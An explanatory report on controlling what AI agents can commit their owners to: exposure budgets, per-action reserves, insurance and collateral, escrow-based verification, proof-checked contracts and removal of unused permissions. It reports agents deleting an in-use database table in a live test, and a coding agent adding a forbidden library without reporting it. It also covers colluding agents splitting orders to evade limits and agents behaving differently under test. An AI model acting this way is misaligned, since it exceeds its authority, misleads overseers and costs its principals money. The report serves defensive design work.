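Archegos's failure cost banks more than $10 billion in total. In December 2024, the Basel Committee (2024) published guidelines on managing counterparty risk, replacing a set written in 1999 after the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The new guidelines cover how banks measure and control these risks internally, and leave the standard formula unchanged. Several of them address what went wrong at Credit Suisse.

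The Basel Committee now expects banks to use several measures of exposure together. A bank should supplement potential future exposure with stress tests, including some designed for a particular customer's weaknesses. It should also watch simple totals that do not depend on a model, such as the gross market value of a customer's positions. Such a total would have shown how large Archegos had become. In March 2021 Archegos had $20 billion of swap positions at Credit Suisse, and the next-largest client had $5 billion. Banks should also check whether their models would have produced realistic figures for Archegos and for Long-Term Capital Management. If a customer's holdings would be hard to sell, the bank should assume that closing them out will take longer or cost more.

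The committee prefers margin that adjusts to the riskiness of the customer's positions. A bank that uses fixed margin has to make sure it is sufficient and also rely on other controls. The guidelines warn about long swaps that do not reset. Under the guidelines, banks should also ask for more margin when a customer discloses too little about its finances, because a bank that sees only its own contracts cannot tell whether the customer has made the same bet elsewhere.

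The guidance on limits is the most relevant to Credit Suisse's failure to act. An independent risk department must approve any exception, and senior managers must approve large ones. Breaches caused by price movements need the same scrutiny as those caused by new trades. If staff believe that only bad data caused a breach, they must still get an exception approved, and it must be small enough for the limit to remain useful while they fix the data.

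The committee gives few numbers, however. It sets no minimum margin for a customer like Archegos or deadline for ending a breach, and it lets banks apply the guidelines in proportion to their size and risks. A bank could still approve repeated exceptions for a profitable client unless its risk department or supervisor refused.

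## The case for giving agents an exposure budget

Credit Suisse had limits on its exposure to Archegos, but they worked only if people enforced them. A company can use software to enforce a limit on an AI agent. Before each action, the software estimates what the action could cost the principal and adds the estimate to a running total for everything already done or promised. If the new total would exceed a ceiling, called an exposure budget, the software blocks the action. Unlike the ledger of commitments, an exposure budget can count a refund offer at less than its face value.

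Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, describe such a system for a company that runs many agents. In their example, 50 purchasing agents each buy for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of losses in a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay well within that figure. But when a supplier's prices jump, all 50 agents see the same alert, and each has good reason to buy immediately. Each order is within its limit, but the total is far more than anyone approved.

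### What an action costs the budget

The charge for an action is based on the loss that would remain after the company cancelled, resold or otherwise recovered whatever it could. A draft order that the agent can still cancel uses very little of the budget, while a signed long-term contract uses a lot. Nobody knows in advance how much the company will recover, so the charge is set at a high percentile of the possible loss, a measure known in finance as value-at-risk.

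In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, the company recovers an average of 75% of what it spends on a purchase and loses the other 25%, but on one purchase in 20 it loses more than 52%. The system charges 52% of each purchase to the budget, so a $20,000 order uses up $10,400, although the average loss on such an order is $5,000.

The agent does not decide the charge. The runtime, the software that carries out the agent's actions, handles an order as follows.

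1. The agent proposes the order.
2. A registry works out what type of action it is from the tool the agent is using, the address the request goes to and the request's format. It ignores the agent's own description. If it cannot identify the action, it picks the most expensive type that fits.
3. A pricing service sets the charge.
4. The runtime checks the charge against three budgets: the agent's, its workflow's (a workflow is a job that several agents may share) and the owner's. If all three have room, it reserves the amount in each. The check and the reservation happen in one indivisible step, so two agents cannot claim the same room.
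5. If the order goes through, the runtime confirms the reservation and the charge stays on all three totals. If the agent abandons the order, or the company gets its money back, the runtime cancels the charge.

Suppose an agent tries to place a $20,000 order when it has $30,000 left in its budget, its workflow has $60,000 left, and the owner has $8,000 left. The runtime refuses the order because other workflows have already used most of what the owner is willing to risk.

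A person can still approve an order that the budget would block. Its exposure then counts against a separate allowance for exceptions, so the normal limit doesn't change and the records show how much extra risk somebody chose to accept. Credit Suisse instead raised Archegos's limit to $50 million, which made the same position look like a smaller breach.

The bookkeeping takes little computing time. Reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second in a test on one computer, though a real system would also have to save each entry to disk and keep its records consistent across several computers. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) also prices every action before it happens, but it takes the charge out of reserve capital.

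### Fifty agents and one price alert

The simulation divides the trading day into 1,000 steps. Each agent has a 5% chance of proposing a purchase at each of the 50 steps after the price alert, and a 0.05% chance at every other step. Fifty agents therefore propose about 125 purchases during those 50 steps and about 24 during the rest of the day. The median purchase is about $15,000, and ordinary purchases alone use roughly 85% of the budget.

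Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times with limits on individual agents and 300 times with a shared budget of $250,000. With only the individual limits, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in every run, even though every purchase was permitted. The losses stayed within tolerance in all the runs with the shared budget.

| Agents | Average loss with individual limits only | Average loss with the budget |
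|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the $250,000 tolerance | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 (2.4 times the tolerance) | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million (9.7 times) | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million (48 times) | About $120,000 |

The figure rises from 2.4 to 48 because 20 times as many agents buy 20 times as much, while the simulation keeps the tolerance at $250,000. A real company would probably accept larger losses as its business grew. But the table still shows why a cap that is safe for ten agents may not be safe for a thousand, and a company can add agents much faster than it can hire buyers.

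Even with a full budget, the company lost only about half of what it could tolerate. The safety margin left the rest unused, because the system budgeted for an unusually bad outcome on each purchase and most purchases turned out better.

The budget also did better than three simpler controls, including a shared cap on the face value of all purchases. When some purchases were refundable and others were final, counting each purchase against the budget according to its type let the agents buy 1.8 times as much as the face-value cap did at the same level of safety. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike, so a company whose agents make only one kind of purchase would gain little over the simpler cap.

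Another was a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once recorded losses reach $250,000. Final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were recorded immediately, and 2.2 times when they were recorded 50 steps late. Knight Capital's staff had the same problem because their screen showed positions only after the trades. The delay would be much worse for the commitments that matter here, because the loss on a 12-month contract may not appear for months.

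Limits on individual purchases also failed against agents that worked together to move $1.5 million in small orders. Every order passed, and losses came to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 of the $1.5 million no matter how finely the agents divided it, because the charge depends on the money at risk, not the number of orders.

To achieve this safety, the runtime refused purchases that the company might have wanted. It approved every ordinary purchase before the alert but only 14% of purchases during the burst. Buying early may be the right response to rising prices, but the budget restricts justified and mistaken rushes alike. Once the burst had used up the budget, the runtime also refused ordinary purchases until the budget was refilled.

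A bigger budget lets more of the burst through, but with a $500,000 budget the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in up to a third of runs. Two other remedies worked better. When one workflow misbehaved, another workflow that shared its budget completed only 48% of its work, and separate sub-budgets raised that to 89%. Allowing an authority to approve up to 50 exceptions let 93% of the later purchases go ahead and added $75,000 of exposure.

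The most important limitation is that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler constructed the charges rather than learning them from real purchases. Their simulation sets the charges using the same probabilities that later decide how much the company recovers. It therefore tests whether a running total works when the charges are right, not whether a company could find the right charges for its own contracts. When the charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and the ledger did not show it. When they were four times too high, the agents could make only 5% of their purchases by value. A manager would soon notice the second mistake, so it is better to start with charges that are too high. The budget's protection also failed when actions were wrongly labelled or losses had a common cause.

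### How long a charge should last

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget refills at the end of each period, such as a trading day. That works for limiting a sudden rush of orders, but not for commitments that last for months, because the company still owes the money after the budget refills. If the purchasing agent described earlier repeated its day's work five days running, the company could owe $29,450 by Friday, but a budget that reset each night would never show more than $5,890. The simulation showed a similar weakness, with 72% of an attacker's campaign getting through when it was spread over three periods.

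An agent can get around a budget in much the same way if every task comes with a new one. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that reservations keep a group of agents within a shared budget, however many sub-agents they use and however often they retry. The total of reserved and committed amounts starts below the ceiling, and the system allows a new reservation only if the total stays below it. Completing an action moves its amount from reserved to committed without changing the total. But the proof covers only one budget, so someone who splits a goal into ten tasks with $500 each can spend $5,000. Wei and Xiong propose a rolling budget for the principal that continues from one task to the next, so a single service has to track everything the principal's agents do.

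For a contract, the charge should last as long as the obligation does, as it would in the ledger of commitments. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, describe how this could work for an airline whose agent books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. Before the agent accepts an offer, the airline's software applies this test:

committed exposure + reserved exposure + the new offer's maximum ≤ budget

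Suppose the airline has a budget of $100,000. It has confirmed bookings worth $40,000 and has accepted another offer, worth up to $35,000, that the hotel has not yet confirmed. The agent can accept a new offer only if that offer could cost no more than $25,000. As in Zhu and Wang's protocol, a missed deadline does not free the $35,000. The airline releases it only when it has the hotel's signed statement that the offer is closed.

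The maximum must account for conditional charges and cancellation terms, which the standard payment mandates leave out. The agent may not accept an offer that has no maximum. Under that rule, Seymour Cash could not have agreed to the onion contract, whether or not anyone remembered the Onion Futures Act.

Eberhardt and Habiba have specified these controls but not yet built them. Reserving the maximum also brings back the problem of unused budget. A company could combine the two designs by basing the size of each charge on a forecast and keeping the charge in place for as long as the obligation lasts.

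### Harm that has no price

Some of an agent's actions do damage that is hard to express in dollars, such as deleting a shared file or sending a confidential document to the wrong person. Researchers were trying to limit such effects long before agents could buy anything. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.) suggested penalising a robot for changing its surroundings, or giving it a limited "budget" of impact, so that it would not knock over a vase while moving a box. The difficulty was defining a change. A robot that tried to keep everything the same would also resist changes made by people.

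*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) instead compared the situations an agent could still reach after acting with those it could have reached by doing nothing. Similar penalties had mixed results. In the simulated worlds of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a penalty almost always made the agent worse at its task and sometimes led it to destroy newly formed patterns to restore the original scene. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) pointed out that a penalty on the size of an effect treats good and bad effects alike. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) concluded that low impact is hard even to define.

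More recent work uses narrower measures. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have several overseers score a language-model agent's proposed action, then penalise the action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts changes that the user did not authorise. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) returns to the idea of a budget. It estimates how bad each step could be, and if that exceeds what remains of the workflow's budget, the agent has to try a different step.

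*Bounded Agents*, the proposal in which authority can only shrink as it passes from agent to agent, sets six ceilings for each session.

| Ceiling | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | How many times agents may pass authority on |
| Cumulative blast radius | The running total of damage scores |
| Irreversible effects | How many actions the agents may take that nobody can undo |
| Sensitivity class | How confidential the data may be |
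| Cross-domain composition | Combining actions in different parts of the business |
| Compute cost | Spending on computing |

The blast radius comes closest to an exposure budget. The company gives each resource a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity of the data

An entry in one person's calendar scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, an external email 0.78 and the company's main database 0.88. If the coordinating agent has a ceiling of 2 and sends one external email, it has 1.22 left. By default, a sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, or 1.4 here, and the 0.78 its parent has already used counts against it. The sub-agent therefore has 0.62 left, which is enough to change a team document but not to send another external email.

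This covers kinds of harm that a dollar budget would miss, but it is a poor way to limit commitments. An email scores 0.78 whether it thanks a supplier or accepts a million-dollar contract, because the score depends on the resource and not on the message. *Bounded Agents* deliberately leaves the content of individual actions to other controls. Its ceilings also apply to one session at a time, so an agent could stay under them by splitting a plan between two sessions. A company whose agents sign contracts and handle private data would probably need a separate budget for each, since any exchange rate between dollars and leaked records would be arbitrary. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for this by letting a charge consist of several numbers, though they did not test it.

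### The purchasing agent's exposure

The purchasing agent's four commitments left its company owing up to $5,890 at face value and at today's prices. An exposure budget would replace some of those face values with estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that customers claim 30% of the refunds and the sub-agent uses 40% of its authority. The refund offer then counts as 0.3 × $2,000, or $600, and the sub-agent's authority as 0.4 × $500, or $200. The subscription is a fixed sum, so it stays at $990. With the supply contract still at $2,400, the total is $4,190.

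That still assumes that a component will cost $2 for six months. Suppose instead that its price has a monthly volatility of 10% and no tendency to rise or fall. Uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so the 95th percentile of the price after t months is:

$2 × e^(1.645 × 0.10 × √t)

The company buys 200 components a month, with the first delivery a month from now.

| Month | 95th percentile of the price | Cost of 200 |
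|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.36 | $472 |
| 2 | $2.52 | $505 |
| 3 | $2.66 | $532 |
| 4 | $2.78 | $556 |
| 5 | $2.89 | $578 |
| 6 | $2.99 | $598 |

These costs add up to about $3,240, which raises the total for all four commitments.

| Commitment | Face value | With estimated use | With estimated use and high component prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $990 | $990 | $990 |
| Supply contract | $2,400 | $2,400 | $3,240 |
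| Refund offer | $2,000 | $600 | $600 |
| Sub-agent's authority | $500 | $200 | $200 |
| **Total** | **$5,890** | **$4,190** | **$5,030** |

The $3,240 is higher than the 95th percentile of the contract's total cost because it assumes the price is at its 95th percentile in all six months. A price that jumps 18% in the first month may fall back in the second, and a price that reaches $2.99 in the sixth may have been ordinary until then. Under the same assumptions, the 95th percentile of the six-month bill is about $3,140. The difference is only $100 because each month's price starts from the previous month's, so expensive months tend to come together. If monthly prices were independent, high and low months would offset each other and the difference would be much larger.

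Adding percentiles can also give too low a figure. Suppose an agent gives two unrelated guarantees, each with a 4% chance of costing $1,000 and otherwise costing nothing. The 95th percentile of each cost is zero, so the system would charge nothing for either. But the chance that at least one costs $1,000 is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the 95th percentile for the pair is $1,000. An agent could give a hundred such guarantees without using any of its budget, and the company would pay $4,000 on average. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge this defect of value-at-risk and note that expected shortfall does not share it. Expected shortfall, the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, is $800 for each guarantee, so charging that amount would stop the agent after a few.

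The $5,030 also combines a fixed sum, a high estimate and two rough guesses at likely use, so it doesn't correspond to any percentile. It measures what the company may have to pay, whereas Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's charge measures what the company would lose after recovering what it could. If the company could resell the components for most of what they cost, the supply contract would add much less to that charge.

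Even a rough figure like this can let the agent commit to more than face values would. Suppose the agent again has a budget of $5,000, including the $90 it has already paid. At the high component prices, the subscription, the supply contract and all 50 refund offers take up $4,920. The remaining $80 is enough to let the sub-agent spend up to $200. When the company counted face values, it assumed that components would stay at $2, yet the agent could offer only 38 refunds and had nothing left for its sub-agent.

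The extra room depends on the 30% estimate. An agent that used its whole $5,000 budget for refund offers could make them to 416 customers, with a total face value of $16,640. If the product turned out to be faulty and everyone claimed, the company would owe $11,640 more than the budget. It could guard against this by also capping the face value of refund offers, much as banks count the whole of an undrawn credit line when they limit lending to one customer.

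## The case for reserves, collateral and insurance

An exposure budget is a number in software, and nobody has to hold the money it refers to. The vending agent that announced a Happy Hour could never have paid for the orders it accepted. On a stricter view, an agent may take on obligations only up to the amount of money someone has put up to meet them.

The money can come from three places. The principal can set aside a reserve, which makes it more likely that customers and suppliers get paid but leaves the loss with the principal. The party that might fail to perform can hand over collateral, which it forfeits if it fails. Or an insurer can promise to pay for certain losses in return for a premium.

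The choice depends partly on how likely the cost is. Insuring the $990 still due on the purchasing agent's subscription would be pointless, because the company is certain to owe it and an insurer would charge at least as much. Insurance suits the refund offer better. Suppose that at most 20 of the 50 customers normally claim, but there is a 2% chance that the product is faulty and all 50 do. The company could set aside $800 for the first 20 refunds and insure the other 30, worth $1,200. The insurer would expect to pay 2% of $1,200, or $24, and might charge $30. The company would then need $830 instead of $2,000.

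### A reserve for every action

*Insuring Every Action* describes software that would automatically require a reserve. Its author, insurance researcher Hao-Hsuan Chen of National Chengchi University in Taiwan, calls the system the Actuarial Action Interface. The agent has no passwords or payment details of its own. It can only propose an action, which then goes through three stages.

1. **Quote.** The software works out what the action is and compares it with a safe alternative that the contract fixed beforehand. For a large refund, the alternative is a draft for a person to approve. For deleting a database table, it is a note of the proposed deletion. The quote is the estimated extra loss from going ahead instead of taking the safe alternative, plus a safety margin.
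2. **Bind.** If the quote fits within what remains of a shared budget, the software reserves that amount and issues a permission for the action. If it does not fit, the software takes the safe alternative or asks a person to decide.
3. **Commit.** Before carrying out the action, the software checks that the action, the contract and the relevant facts still match the quote. If anything has changed, the action needs a new quote.

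Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, explains why the contract has to fix the safe alternative in advance. The charge is the action's risk minus the alternative's, so a company that could choose the alternative later would pick a risky one to lower the charge.

The system offers a guarantee about the total loss. Let α₁ be the chance that the loss from the first action exceeds its reserve, α₂ the same chance for the second, and so on up to the last action, T. The chance that at least one loss exceeds its reserve cannot be more than the sum of these separate chances:

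P(at least one loss exceeds its reserve) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T ≤ α

If no loss exceeds its reserve, the total loss cannot exceed the total of the reserves, which the software keeps within the budget. The company therefore chooses α, the acceptable probability that at least one loss exceeds its reserve, and divides it among the actions. If α is 5% and is divided equally among 100 actions, each reserve must cover its action's loss with a probability of at least 99.95%. Total losses then stay within total reserves with a probability of at least 95%.

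This solves the problem with the guarantees discussed earlier. Each had a 4% chance of costing $1,000, so a charge based on the 95th percentile was zero. If the agent can give two guarantees and α is 5%, each reserve can be too small at most 2.5% of the time. The 4% chance of a loss exceeds that limit, so each reserve must be the full $1,000.

However, the method ties up a lot of money because it does not assume that losses are unrelated. The reserves for 100 such guarantees would come to $100,000. If the losses were unrelated, the guarantees would cost no more than $7,000 in 95% of cases. The software also keeps the whole reserve charged to the budget when an action turns out well, and records the difference only for use in later pricing.

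The guarantee depends on every reserve being large enough with the stated probability, given everything that has happened so far. *Insuring Every Action* leaves a direct test of that assumption for later work. The guarantee also does not limit the size of losses in the remaining 5% of cases.

### How much capital the agents needed

Chen tested the system on simulated and recorded actions in four settings. The main measure was the reserve capital needed to release half of the agents' authority, meaning half of the actions that carried a charge. Some settings gave more weight to larger and riskier actions.

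| Setting | Test material | Reserve needed to release half the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated requests | 289 |
| Online shop | 30 recorded sessions | 576 |
| Airline | 30 recorded sessions | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 recorded sessions with three models | 6,457 |

The database figure is 22 times the refund figure. (One passage puts the database figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested, but also says that 8,000 released 55% of the authority, so 6,457 is more likely to be right.) The settings rank roughly by how hard it is to undo the worst action in each. Chen chose the costs, so the differences apply to these four set-ups, not to whole industries.

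In the refund simulation, agents lost an average of $302 with no controls. A budget of 400 released 63% of their authority and cut the average loss to $52. With a budget of 1,000, every action went through and the average loss was $302 again. The database results changed more abruptly. There were no losses with a budget of 5,250, but a budget of 6,500 was large enough to cover a destructive action, so the system allowed it. Agents carried it out in 53% of sessions and lost an average of $947, close to the roughly $1,075 they lost with no controls.

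Chen also ran a live test in which three inexpensive models each attempted two database tasks five times. With a budget of 500, the system prevented every loss because every harmful action exceeded the budget. With a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models deleted an in-use table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed deleting it in the other three. The models also differed in how often they proposed further risky actions after a refusal, but the model that did so most on one task did so least on the other. An insurer would therefore want a record for each model on each type of task, and five runs are far too few to provide one.

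### Small promises that need no reserve

The interface sorts actions into seven classes. It approves three of them in advance without requiring a reserve: reading data, adding records, and paying or crediting small amounts. Without this exemption, the agent would need a reserve for every trivial action. But small commitments can add up. In one stress test with a budget of 500, the system refused a single $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675, but issued ten $50 coupons because they needed none.

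Chen's revised rules add together what the company promises one customer over a period. The reserve for a total of E dollars is:

reserve = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if that is negative

The first $50 coupon still adds nothing to the reserve, but each of the next nine adds 75, so the ten coupons need the same reserve of 675 as the refund. Chen proves that this holds in general. The system charges each action for the change in the required reserve, so the intermediate amounts cancel and only the final total matters. If the system charged for the coupons one at a time, it would still issue seven before the budget ran out. Under the revised rules, it therefore calculates the charge for the whole set before issuing any coupons, which requires advance notice that more are coming.

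The proof covers only commitments that the company counts together. Suppose the purchasing agent gave 50 customers $40 of store credit each instead of offering them refunds. Each customer's total would be below $50, so the company would have promised $2,000 with no reserve. If it counted all 50 customers together, the reserve would be 1.5 × ($2,000 − $50), or $2,925, which is more than it could owe. Chen recommends grouping related accounts and types of action so that nobody can avoid the charge by splitting a transaction. To limit its total obligations, a company needs a broader group that covers everything its agents have promised to anyone.

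### Escrow, collateral and an underwriter

A company may also hire an agent that belongs to someone else. For this case, *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for who holds the money and who gets it if the job fails.

For a job such as writing a report, the client risks only the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the work. But an agent that trades currency must handle the client's money before anyone can check the result. For such jobs, the client can also pay a premium to an underwriter, who agrees to cover certain losses and may require collateral from the agent's provider.

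In one example, an agent converts $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2. The client pays a premium of $0.20 and the provider puts up $1 of collateral. If the agent loses the money in a way the policy covers, the client gets the fee back and claims the loss from the underwriter, up to the policy's limit. The provider's collateral helps pay the claim. If the provider refuses to put up collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person explicitly accepts the whole risk.

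Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs of the second kind, with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter set its premiums as follows:

premium = estimated chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

The loading pays for the underwriter's costs and profit. For a $100 job with a 15% chance of failure and $50 of collateral, the premium would be $7.50 with no loading and $9 with a 20% loading.

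With no loading, clients insured 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up 1,412 in debt even though it knew every job's true risk. With a loading of 100%, clients insured only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter stayed solvent at every loading of 10% or more.

These figures overstate how much insurance helped clients, because the losses exclude the premiums they paid. Most of the benefit came from moving losses to the underwriter. Clients also cancelled some risky jobs after providers refused to put up collateral for them, which prevented between 12% and 23% of failures across the different loadings.

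### What an insurer would need to know

Hua and colleagues regard estimating the risk as the main difficulty. In their simulation, when the underwriter missed all of the risk, it charged nothing, clients insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended up 67,483 in debt. Clients appeared to be well protected because the simulation counted every claim as paid, but a real underwriter would have run out of money.

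Insurers could collect data on agents over time, as they have for cars and houses. But an agent's provider can replace the underlying model overnight, and the live database test suggests that the old model's record may be of little use in predicting how the new one will behave. An insurer could respond by charging more after each change or by covering only models it had tested.

Agents that use the same model may also fail together, but the simulation assumes that each job fails independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year, so it expects to pay $100,000 a year. If the losses are unrelated, claims will exceed $180,000 in fewer than one year in 100. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw causes all the losses, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 million.

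Insurance can also make owners less careful, which insurers call moral hazard. In the refund example, the company pays for the first 20 claims and loses nothing more if the other 30 customers claim too, so it has less reason to check the product or the agent's offers. The insurer could give the company something to lose by making it pay a fifth of each further refund, as collateral does for an agent's provider. The simulation cannot show how well this works, because in it, insurance and collateral do not change how carefully anyone behaves. Competition could weaken these terms, as it weakened Credit Suisse's terms for Archegos.

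Some harms have no agreed price. Hua and colleagues mention defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm. An insurer could pay a fixed sum for each leaked medical record, but the payment would not make the record private again. This is a strong objection to relying on insurance for everything an agent does. It matters less for subscriptions, supply contracts and refunds, where the principal usually owes money.

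### Deciding whether the agent failed

Someone has to decide whether the agent did what it promised before anyone can forfeit collateral or collect on an insurance policy. Checking every job thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes adjusting the checks to the risk. The paper compares its protocol to a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers in a financial market and requires more collateral, or margin, from members with riskier positions.

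RAILS gives each job an exposure score before the work begins. The score depends on what the agent may do, how much money is at stake, how vague the task is, how hard its effects are to undo, the agent's past record and the sensitivity of the field. The score then puts the job into one of four bands.

| Exposure | Checks | Payment | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One automatic check | Immediate | None |
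| Moderate | An automatic check and a judgment of the work's quality | After a short period for appeals | Small |
| Elevated | Several different checks | Held in escrow | Moderate |
| Critical | Several checks and a human arbiter | Final only after a longer delay | Full |

In an invented example from the moderate band, a company hires a coding agent to fix a payment bug for $1,500, with $500 of collateral. The agent fixes the bug but adds a software library that the contract forbids without approval. An AI judge passes the work, partly because the agent reported no problems. That verdict doesn't count under the protocol because the contract requires stronger evidence than the agent's own word, and an automatic check finds the library. The company pays $1,300 and keeps $200 to cover removing the library. The $500 stays on hold for 24 hours in case either side appeals.

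The same method could catch mistakes that payment limits miss. In another example, a user needs a 100-watt laptop charger and sets a limit of $60. The agent buys a 65-watt charger for $45, and the merchant delivers what the agent ordered. The payment is valid, and the mistake is detected only when the protocol compares the product's specification with the user's request.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan specify the protocol but do not test it, and they let whoever runs it set the boundaries between the bands. RAILS scores one job at a time, whereas a clearing house sets margin according to a member's whole position. An agent could therefore commit to 200 low-exposure jobs without putting up any collateral, unless the score also took its other open jobs into account.

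### Promises that an agent cannot break

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue that compensation after the damage cannot undo every harm, so they try to make it impossible for the agent to break the contract. The parties write the contract in a formal language, and the agent can act only through a program called the Airlock. With each action, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the contract's terms will hold whatever the outcome. The Airlock checks the proof and refuses the action if the proof contains any error. Nobody has to trust the agent to find a correct proof, because checking one is easy even when finding it can be hard.

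In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract limits total commitments to €2,000, including fees. It allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock blocks the booking. When the agent asks for a rating, the hotel gets a 5. The agent then books a different hotel for €900 and can no longer prove that a booking over €1,100 would stay within the limit.

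The Airlock also blocks the agent if a fraudulent email persuades it to send the passport to another address. It can do this without detecting the fraud, because the address is not the consulate's. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and the visa has been granted, the Airlock releases a €300 fee from escrow without asking the family.

The contract starts only if its terms already hold. Every action the Airlock accepts keeps them true, and between actions a control program does the same, ending the contract if necessary. The terms are therefore guaranteed to hold from start to finish, even if the agent is malicious. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised this argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

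The guarantee still depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. If a hotel can charge more than the maximum in the booking tool's description, the family could owe more than €2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that deposits or insurance could cover such failures, so a proof would not entirely remove the need for money. The contract can also omit a necessary condition. If it requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent can satisfy every term and still arrange a useless trip.

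For the purchasing agent, a proven limit on total obligations would be as strict as the ledger that counts every commitment at its maximum, because each proof must cover every possible outcome. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough, and with little enough computing power, to get useful work done.

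## The case for removing powers instead of measuring exposure

The remaining option is to withhold the power to make a commitment. If an agent cannot sign a lease, its company has no rent to forecast and needs no reserve to cover it. The founders of Andon Labs did this when they signed the lease on Luna's shop themselves. The drawback is that a person then has to make the commitment, or the business has to operate without it.

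Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in their own names, make the fullest argument for withholding powers. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they examine which of the methods banks use for credit losses work for agents. They conclude that when nobody can undo a harm, the only effective safeguard is to make the harmful action impossible. Their paper is preliminary, and its figures illustrate the model rather than describe real agents.

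### From expected loss to expected harm

A bank calculates its expected loss on a loan like this:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × exposure at default

For the $64 million exposure at default worked out earlier, a 2% chance of default and a loss of half the debt would give an expected loss of $640,000. Nagaraj and Lee translate each term for an agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

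- The **probability** depends on how many steps the agent takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At 0.4% a step, that is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24.
- **Severity** is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that the company cannot recover. The recoverable share is the chance of noticing the harm in time, multiplied by the chance of then repairing it.
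- **Reach**, or "blast radius", is the money, records, accounts and systems that the action could affect.

Suppose an agent has access to $50,000 and takes 12 steps without a check, with a 4.7% chance of sending the whole sum to the wrong account during those steps. If it does, the company has an 80% chance of noticing in time and then a 75% chance of getting the money back, so it loses 40% of the sum on average. The expected harm is 4.7% × 40% × $50,000, or $940. This figure ignores wrong-way risk, since an attack could worsen all three terms at once.

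### Permissions that nobody uses

An agent's reach includes things it could do but normally doesn't. Banks count part of an undrawn credit line as exposure, and Nagaraj and Lee propose a "capability conversion factor" that does the same for an agent's unused capabilities. These include dormant permissions, tools the agent never calls, and ways to gain more access. An attacker who takes control of the agent can use them. In one of the paper's simulations, an attack multiplies an agent's reach by 2.5.

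For example, the purchasing agent might buy $400 of components a month through a supplier account that accepts orders of up to $20,000. With the 40% factor that banks apply to ordinary credit lines, the exposure would be $400 + 0.4 × $19,600, or $8,240. But an attacker would have little reason to stop at 40%, so a factor close to 100% seems safer. Banks can estimate their factors from years of defaults, but companies have no comparable record of hijacked agents, and attackers change their methods. Nagaraj and Lee therefore leave estimating such figures as an open problem.

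Removing an unused permission is usually better than estimating a factor for it. A bank earns fees on an undrawn credit line and may have promised to keep it open, but a company gains nothing from a permission its agent never uses. Lowering the limit on the supplier account to $1,000 would remove $19,000 of possible exposure at almost no cost.

### Which bank methods transfer

Nagaraj and Lee go through the main concepts of bank risk management and judge how well each one applies to agents.

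| Bank concept | Counterpart for agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence: the business, an independent risk team and auditors | The same three groups | Yes |
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Review of a model's design | Review of the agent's design and safeguards | Yes |
| One common factor behind many defaults | One attack behind many failures | Yes |
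| Reverse stress testing, which starts from a failure and looks for causes | Search for what could cause a catastrophe | Yes, and it matters more |
| Independent challenge to a model | Red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the agent misbehave | Partly; attackers adapt |
| Ongoing monitoring | Records of the agent's behaviour and of changes to its model | Partly; agents may behave differently under test |
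| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action | Partly; there is little data and it dates quickly |
| Loss given default | Severity | Partly; recovery depends on noticing the harm |
| Exposure at default and conversion factors | Reach and the capability conversion factor | Partly; attacks activate dormant permissions |
| Expected loss formula | Expected harm formula | In structure; its terms rise together |
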